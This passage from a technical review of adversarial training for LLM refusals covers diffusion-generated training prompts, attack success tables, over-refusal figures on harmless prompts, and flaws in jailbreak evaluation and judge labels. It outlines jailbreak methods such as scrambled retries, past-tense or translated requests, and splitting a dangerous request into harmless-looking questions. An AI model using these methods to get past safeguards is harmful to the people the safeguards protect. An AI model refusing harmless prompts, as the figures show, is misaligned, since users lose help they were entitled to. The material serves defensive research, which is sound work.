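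Schmidt and colleagues let σ² grow in proportion to √d. With a suitable constant of proportionality, one training image is enough for 99 percent accuracy when there is no attacker, but a robust classifier needs a number of images proportional to ε²√d, and they prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. Quadrupling the image size therefore doubles the data needed.

They saw a similar gap on real photographs. Under attack, a network trained adversarially on CIFAR10 correctly classified nearly all of its training images but only 47 percent of new ones. Without an attack, it got 87 percent of new images right.

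The amount of extra data needed depends on the problem. In a second model, where each input value is 1 or −1, a classifier that rounds its inputs needs far fewer examples. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that in some simple models, extra data at first widens the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers. These results make it plausible that language models are trained on too few prompts, but they don't establish how many prompts a language model needs.

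Extra images don't have to come from people. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) point out that part of the error comes from perturbations changing the classifier's answer, which a developer can measure without knowing the right answer.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over a series of steps. They chose the class of each image, so every image came with a label. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR10 test images that one network classified correctly under attack. The number of training steps was the same in every row.

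| Generated images | At the best point in training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| 100,000 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| 1 million | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| 50 million | 64.5 | 64.5 |

Without generated images, the network lost nine points by training too long on the same pictures. Adding a million generated images removed that loss, and another 49 million added only about a point. Image quality also mattered, and the network scored 57.8 percent with a million crude images made in 5 steps instead of 20. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains from training classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal vectors.

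### Sampling prompts that fit a harmful answer

Hu and colleagues apply the same idea to refusals in a method called distributional adversarial training (DAT). They use LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in missing tokens in any order. An ordinary language model generates an answer y from a prompt x, but LLaDA can also generate the prompt from a fixed answer. The harmful answer takes the place of the class label used for images.

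Ideally, this samples prompts in proportion to

q(x | y) ∝ q(x) × q(y | x),

where q(x) is how often the prompt occurs in real text and q(y | x) is how likely it is to lead to the answer. A string of odd tokens may be very effective against one model, but almost nobody writes it, so q(x) is tiny. A past-tense question can score well on both counts.

Training works as follows:

1. Take 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each with the start of a compliant answer.
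2. Fix that answer and have LLaDA fill in 1,000 different prompts for it.
3. Send the prompts to the model that is to be trained, have a judge score its answers, and keep the 16 prompts per request that drew the most harmful ones.
4. Perturb the embeddings of these 1,600 prompts, as in continuous adversarial training (CAT), and train the model to refuse.
5. Train on ordinary conversations as well, with a penalty D for moving away from the original model's answers.

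If g(x | y) is the distribution from which LLaDA draws prompts, the objective is to minimise

E_y E_{x∼g(x|y)} [ max_δ ( log p(y | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) ) ] + λD.

The outer averages address the missing prompts, and the maximum addresses the search around each prompt. The penalty has weight λ.

### What the bound guarantees

Let R_g be the average worst-case loss on LLaDA's prompts, without the penalty. Hu and colleagues prove that

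|R − R_g| ≤ 2Mε.

M is the largest possible size of the loss. Here ε is the average distance between the real distribution of prompts for a harmful answer and LLaDA's distribution, not the radius of a perturbation. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose real users phrase a request in the present tense 60 percent of the time and in the past tense 40 percent, while LLaDA uses the present tense 90 percent of the time and the past tense 10 percent. Matching the two distributions requires moving 30 percent of the probability, so ε is 0.3. If the loss is −1 on present-tense prompts and 1 on past-tense ones, the real average is −0.2 and LLaDA's is −0.8. The difference is 0.6, which equals 2 × 1 × 0.3. The general proof is the same calculation, because moving a share ε of the probability from prompts with loss −M to prompts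 with loss M changes the average by 2Mε.

The bound gives a reason to want a better generator, but it can't certify a trained model. Nobody can measure ε, because the real distribution of harmful prompts is unknown. The losses in DAT are unbounded logarithms, and the researchers removed the cut-offs that CAT uses to limit them, so there is no finite M unless a developer adds a new limit. The bound also assumes unfiltered samples and the full range of harmful answers, whereas the training set is a filtered selection of 16 prompts per request. Like Self-RedTeam's theorem, the bound can't rule out a model that refuses everything.

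### Results on two models

Hu and colleagues tested DAT on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which was not used in training. The Best-of-N attack sends 1,000 randomly scrambled versions of a request, and repeated sampling sends the plain request 1,000 times. Inpainting sends 1,024 prompts that a diffusion language model wrote to fit a harmful answer. The table gives attack success rates in percent, followed by the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model answered.

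| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated sampling | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
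| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

On Llama, the worst-case attack success rate was 36 percent with DAT and 77 percent with the next best method. On Qwen, the rates were 18 and 75 percent. The results for DAT without perturbations support the division into two errors. This version resisted inpainting even better than full DAT, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 88 percent of requests. CAT resisted Best-of-N better than this version did but was vulnerable to inpainting.

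The comparison with CAT is not perfectly controlled. Hu and colleagues say they matched the optimiser settings, but their appendix lists different learning rates and batch sizes for the two methods on Llama, and twice as many attack steps for DAT as for CAT on Qwen.

They also varied the number of prompts per request on Llama. Inpainting succeeded 54 percent of the time with one prompt per request and 22 percent with 16, while the model answered about 40 percent of XSTest prompts throughout. In the main table, inpainting succeeded 32 percent of the time against a model that also trained on 16 prompts per request but answered 46 percent of XSTest, so the two experiments probably balanced safety and helpfulness differently. Hu and colleagues take the trend as support for their bound. But extra samples only represent LLaDA's output more fully. They don't make that output more like real users'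 prompts, so ε stays the same.

Another experiment compared the 16 best prompts per request with the 16 worst, at equal rates of compliance on harmless prompts. Inpainting succeeded 22 percent of the time after training on the best prompts and 61 percent after training on the worst. One good prompt per request was more useful than 16 bad ones. The worst of 1,000 samples may hardly contain a harmful request, so this comparison exaggerates the value of careful filtering. A comparison with 16 random samples would have been more informative for a developer deciding whether to filter.

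### A test from the same kind of generator

Nearly all of DAT's advantage comes from inpainting, the attack that most resembles its training data. The test requests were new, but the same kind of model wrote the attack prompts in the same way as the training prompts. On Llama, the other four attacks together must have succeeded against DAT on between 8 and 18 of the 100 requests, depending on how much their successes overlapped. The range is 4 to 10 for MixAT and 13 to 17 for CAT. On Qwen, DAT's range is 5 to 8, about the same as MixAT's 5 to 7 and clearly better than CAT's 14 to 34.

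Inpainting still exposes a real weakness, because it broke every earlier defence in the test. Inpainting prompts that worked on Llama 3 also transferred to five other models more often than GCG or Best-of-N prompts did, which suggests that they exploit something the models share. But Hu and colleagues give past-tense and translated requests as examples of the gap DAT is meant to close and test neither, so it is unknown whether DAT closes that gap.

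The evidence that LLaDA's prompts are varied has a similar limit. The prompts were less similar to one another on average than those from GCG and Best-of-N, but both of those methods start from the original request and keep most of its wording. Comparing LLaDA with a language model that rewrites requests would have been a harder test.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues later tested the released DAT models with their own versions of the attacks. At least one attack succeeded on 47 percent of requests for Llama and 44 percent for Qwen, whereas Hu and colleagues had reported 36 and 18 percent. Most of the increase came from PAIR, which succeeded on 35 percent of requests for Qwen instead of none. Their version of PAIR was stronger against every model, including the originals, so the increase isn't specific to DAT, but it does mean that the earlier figures for readable attacks were too low. DAT was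 still much safer than latent adversarial training, which had a worst-case rate of 96 percent on Llama.

### The cost in harmless prompts

DAT reduced the number of XSTest prompts answered, out of 250, from 165 to 116 on Llama and from 187 to 116 on Qwen. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests hardly changed for Llama and fell by 1.6 to 4.6 points for Qwen, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed most of the damage. Hu and colleagues could reduce the damage by changing the penalty weight and the number of attack steps. They report that, at compliance close to the original Llama's, DAT resisted inpainting about as well as the earlier methods.

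The new prompts may not be the main cause of over-refusal, because CAT left Llama with exactly the same score on XSTest. The wording of the refusals may also contribute. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 responses by DAT's Qwen model to harmful requests, 99.66 percent were the same short sentence. Kim and Kim had already linked such stock refusals to over-refusal.

In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' tests, DAT's version of Qwen also refused 14 of XSTest's 25 harmless questions about historical events, while the original model answered all 25.

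Replacing the stock refusal did not stop models from refusing too many harmless prompts. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' own method, which trains a model towards the varied refusals it already gives to plain requests, cut worst-case attack success to 14 percent on Qwen and 8 percent on Llama. But Qwen then answered only 31 percent of XSTest. Llama answered 44 percent, even though its training included 500 harmless prompts that look harmful. Two rounds of this training on top of DAT cut Qwen's worst-case rate to 1 percent, and the model answered 35 percent of XSTest.

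### Other sources of varied prompts

*CHASE* (2026) widens coverage with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning instead of a diffusion model. To test whether the source of the attacks matters, the researchers ran the same defender training twice, once on their attacker's rewrites and once on prompts collected from PAIR. Training on the rewrites reduced attack success by 43.2 percent on average, compared with 28.6 percent for the PAIR prompts. The defender trained on PAIR prompts did well against PAIR but much worse against AutoDAN, TAP and other attacks that work differently.

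This supports the case for broad coverage but does not show that diffusion models provide it best. A direct test would train one model on prompts generated by diffusion models and another on the same number of rewrites or user-invented jailbreaks, perturbing the embeddings in both cases. It would then attack both models with prompts from a source that neither had seen.

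## Testing whether the refusals hold

A fair test needs prompts from a source the model has never seen, attacks that adapt to the model, harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and a reliable way to tell harmful answers from safe ones. Many published tests lack at least one of these, which can make a defence look stronger than it is.

### New requests, new attacks and attackers that adapt

A model that refuses a test request it was trained on, such as one for a fake bakery review, may only have memorised the example. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out that scores also rise when the training and test requests merely come from similar sources. They want dataset makers to publish separate training and test sets and release new test requests every few months. Hu and colleagues kept training and test requests separate by training on HarmBench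 and testing on JailbreakBench.

The test should also use kinds of attack that are new to the model, and it isn't always obvious which ones are. R2D2 was trained on GCG's odd strings and resisted both those and AutoDAN's readable prompts, but it did not resist PAIR's prompts. Beyer and colleagues point out that GCG and AutoDAN are both designed to make the model open its answer with the same compliant sentence, which R2D2 had learned to avoid, while PAIR relies on that sentence much less.

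A fixed set of attack prompts contains whatever worked on some earlier model, but a real attacker can study the new one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks that defeated 12 published defences, with success rates above 90 percent for most of them. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of these defences.

Attacks can also fail because the tester ran them badly. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable settings, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent. Without a system prompt, it was 47 percent. On Llama 2, mishandling a single invisible space cut the success rate by 28 percent. A developer who sees a low success rate should check that the same attack works on the undefended model.

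Many tests also check only the model's most likely answer. *MixAT* sampled ten answers to each attack on one of its trained models. Raising the temperature hardly changed the average rate of harmful answers, but it increased the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

### Average success and worst-case success

Suppose a developer runs four attacks on ten harmful requests, numbered 1 to 10, against two models. The results below are invented.

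| Attack | Requests that succeed on model A | Requests that succeed on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Odd suffix | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |
| Role-play | 3, 7 | 1, 4 |
| Past tense | 3, 7 | 2, 9 |
| Persuasion | 3, 7 | 5, 10 |
| Average attack success | 20% | 20% |
| Requests broken by at least one attack | 20% | 80% |

The averages are equal, but someone who tries all four attacks gets model A to help with two harmful requests and model B to help with eight. Averages are also easy to lower, since adding a fifth attack that never works would bring both down to 16 percent and leave the last row unchanged.

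Real results can look like model B's. *MixAT* reports tests of seven attacks on a Llama 3 model that had undergone continuous adversarial training (CAT). The attacks' individual success rates ranged from 0 to 70 percent and averaged 23 percent, but at least one attack worked on 82.5 percent of the requests.

Averaging harm scores hides failures. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which tested a defence on 33 models, reports that the average harmfulness of answers to malicious prompts fell from 6.65 to 4.48 on a ten-point scale. But 27 percent of the answers still scored 8 or more.

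One weakness of the worst-case rate is that it rises with the attacker's effort. If an attack works on 2 percent of tries, 100 independent tries have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Two worst-case rates are comparable only if they come from the same attacks with the same number of tries.

### Robustness gained by refusing more

A worst-case rate, like an average one, is hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate. Beyer and colleagues found that many papers on defences report only tests of general ability, which measure over-refusal poorly. The over-refusal rate also depends on which harmless prompts are used. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared several defences and found consistently more over-refusal on XSTest than on ordinary prompts from a public collection of conversations.

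Sometimes one method both stops more attacks and refuses fewer harmless prompts. *TERM* (2026) plots these two rates for each defence, and its own method did better on both for all three models. More often, one method stops more attacks and the other refuses fewer harmless prompts. For example, neither method is clearly better if method A lets 10 percent of attacks succeed and refuses 40 percent of harmless prompts, while method B lets 20 percent succeed and refuses 10 percent.

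The developer can settle this by training each method at several strengths, for instance by changing the share of harmless examples. These results are also invented:

| Strength | A: attacks that succeed | A: harmless refused | B: attacks that succeed | B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 10% | 35% | 5% |
| Medium | 22% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| High | 10% | 40% | 12% | 20% |

When both methods refuse 10 percent of harmless prompts, attacks succeed 40 percent of the time against A and 20 percent against B. When both refuse 20 percent, the figures are 22 and 12 percent. B is better at both levels, even though A has the lowest attack success rate in the table. Nobody has tested B at 40 percent over-refusal, so the two methods can't be compared at that level.

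*MixAT* reports results for two versions of Llama 3 that answer harmless prompts at nearly the same rate. The version trained with CAT answered 121 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, and the version trained with MixAT and some GCG suffixes answered 119. At least one attack succeeded on 33 of 40 harmful requests for the CAT version and on 6 of 40 for the MixAT version. A general increase in refusals can't explain a gap that large, although the MixAT version had the advantage of training on two of the seven kinds of attack in the test.

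Chance can't explain it either, but 40 requests are too few for finer comparisons. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 tries are compatible with a true rate from 42 to 58 percent. By the same method, 6 successes in 40 are compatible with a rate from about 6 to 30 percent.

A developer with only one version of each model can compare it with a program that refuses half of all prompts at random. Such a program would halve both the attack success rate and the share of harmless prompts answered. The table makes this comparison using *MixAT*'s figures, with attack success averaged over the seven attacks.

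| Model | Attack success | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 48% | 98% |
| Original with half of prompts refused at random | 24% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B after CAT | 23% | 48% |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 90% | 99% |
| Original with half of prompts refused at random | 45% | 49% |
| Zephyr 7B after CAT | 17% | 50% |

CAT was much better than a coin toss on Zephyr, but no better on Llama 3 by these two measures. The comparison makes the coin toss look better than it is, because it would also refuse half of all everyday prompts and eventually comply under any repeated attack. Still, a method that can't clearly beat it on a hard test of over-refusal has probably not taught the model much about which requests are harmful.

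### How often the judge is wrong

All of these rates depend on a judge's labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how reliable such labels are when a model is under attack. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The StrongREJECT judge flagged answers as harmful, and people scored 6,642 of those answers from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. When the researchers rechecked 90 of the labelling tasks, they agreed with 95 percent of the labels.

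People found only 1,437 (22 percent) of the answers harmful. The researchers then gave four other judges a sample that was half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58 percent of those from a larger Gemma model.

Changing the score at which a judge calls an answer harmful didn't solve the problem. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, a judge called JailJudge ranked a random harmful answer above a random harmless one between 48 and 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't solve it either, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

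The near-chance accuracy comes from a sample of answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which are unusually hard to label. Plain refusals are easy to label, so accuracy across all answers would be much higher. But the flagged answers determine the attack success rate. The study can't show how much harm StrongREJECT misses, because nobody labelled the answers it rated as safe.

The researchers corrected for false alarms by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really were harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 scrambled versions of each request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, 1,000 safe answers will produce at least one false success 63 percent of the time.

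Hu and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, so some of the successes counted in the 99 percent rate they report for Best-of-N on the original Llama 3 may be false alarms. If so, their defence improved on the original model by less than they reported.

The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 22 percent, a single flagged answer is probably a false alarm. If the judge's errors were independent, ten flagged answers would include at least one harmful answer 92 percent of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, since a judge that is wrong about one answer to a request is likely to be wrong about others. The researchers also picked out 41 requests on which the judges were right 70 percent of the time, but they chose these requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new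 answers may be lower.

The study included no adversarially trained models, so it doesn't show which defences would change places in a ranking. Other evidence suggests that some would. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million answers and found that they disagreed by up to 24 percent depending on the model and up to 25 percent depending on the attack. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points.

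An error of that size could look like a successful defence. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests and the judge misses a tenth of those answers, so the measured rate is 18 percent. Training then changes the model's style but not what it helps with, and the judge misses 34 percent of the harmful answers. The measured rate falls to 13 percent, although the model is as harmful as before. To catch this, Beyer and colleagues suggest that people check about 100 answers for every new attack or defence.

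### Is the field making progress?

Some researchers think the whole field has problems like these. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers.

In research on image classifiers, attacks can change an image only by a fixed amount, and the classifier's errors are easy to count. Even so, the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and researchers have repeatedly overestimated their defences. Rando and colleagues therefore see little reason to trust claims of success with language models, where conditions are worse.

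Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer from a language model, and attackers can send any text they like. It also isn't clear what should count as an attack. For example, asking a model to repeat dangerous text the user supplied produces harmful output but reveals no new weakness.

Developers also lack a dependable way to find the worst prompts. Gradient searches outperform people at attacking image classifiers, but people still find jailbreaks that automatic searches miss. Adversarial training therefore has to use known attacks or perturbed vectors, and neither guarantees how the model will respond to other prompts.

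A defence that filters answers using a method similar to the judge's can score almost perfectly and still let through any harmful answers the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers often can't repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues accept that ordinary attacks may succeed less often against newer models, but say that resistance to the strongest attacks has barely improved. They also question whether jailbreaks are an easier problem than adversarial images. A model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context, but they note that a user can split such a request into questions that each look harmless.

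One reply is to study narrower tasks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing whether an attack can make a model use a slur, or reveal a key it should give out only after a secret phrase. Both are much easier to check than harm in general. IH-Challenge trains on tasks like these, and human attackers succeeded about a third as often against the trained model as they had before training.

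Rando and colleagues also recommend well-defined problems for scientific work, so the two sides disagree less than the title suggests. The main risk, which Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge, is that narrow tasks miss important failures. People experimenting directly with chat models discovered that past-tense or politely worded requests get past refusals, two weaknesses that automatic attacks had not revealed.

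Some defences have improved against stronger attackers. A model can do better on a fixed test by learning its patterns, but that can't explain better results against an attacker that revises its prompts. GPT-Red found more working prompt injections than human red-teamers did in scenarios from a 2025 competition. In the same kind of scenario, its success rate fell with each new OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards, to below 4 percent for GPT-5.6.

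That rate may still be too optimistic. GPT-Red could adjust its prompts to GPT-5.6, but Wallace and colleagues had trained it only against models up to GPT-5.5. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against the finished IH-Challenge model, the attacker's success rate kept rising.

These results are enough to reject the claim of no progress if that claim covers prompt injection, where a program can often check whether the attack worked. They are weaker evidence about refusals, which neither project focused on, and they don't show what attackers with more time or different ideas could do.

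Rando and colleagues show that researchers can't yet measure worst-case safety well. Safety may still have improved, since poor measurements can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. A developer can credibly report how often a model withstood particular attacks, along with the number of tries, the over-refusal rate and a sample of labels that people have checked. No current test can support the claim that a model will refuse every harmful request.
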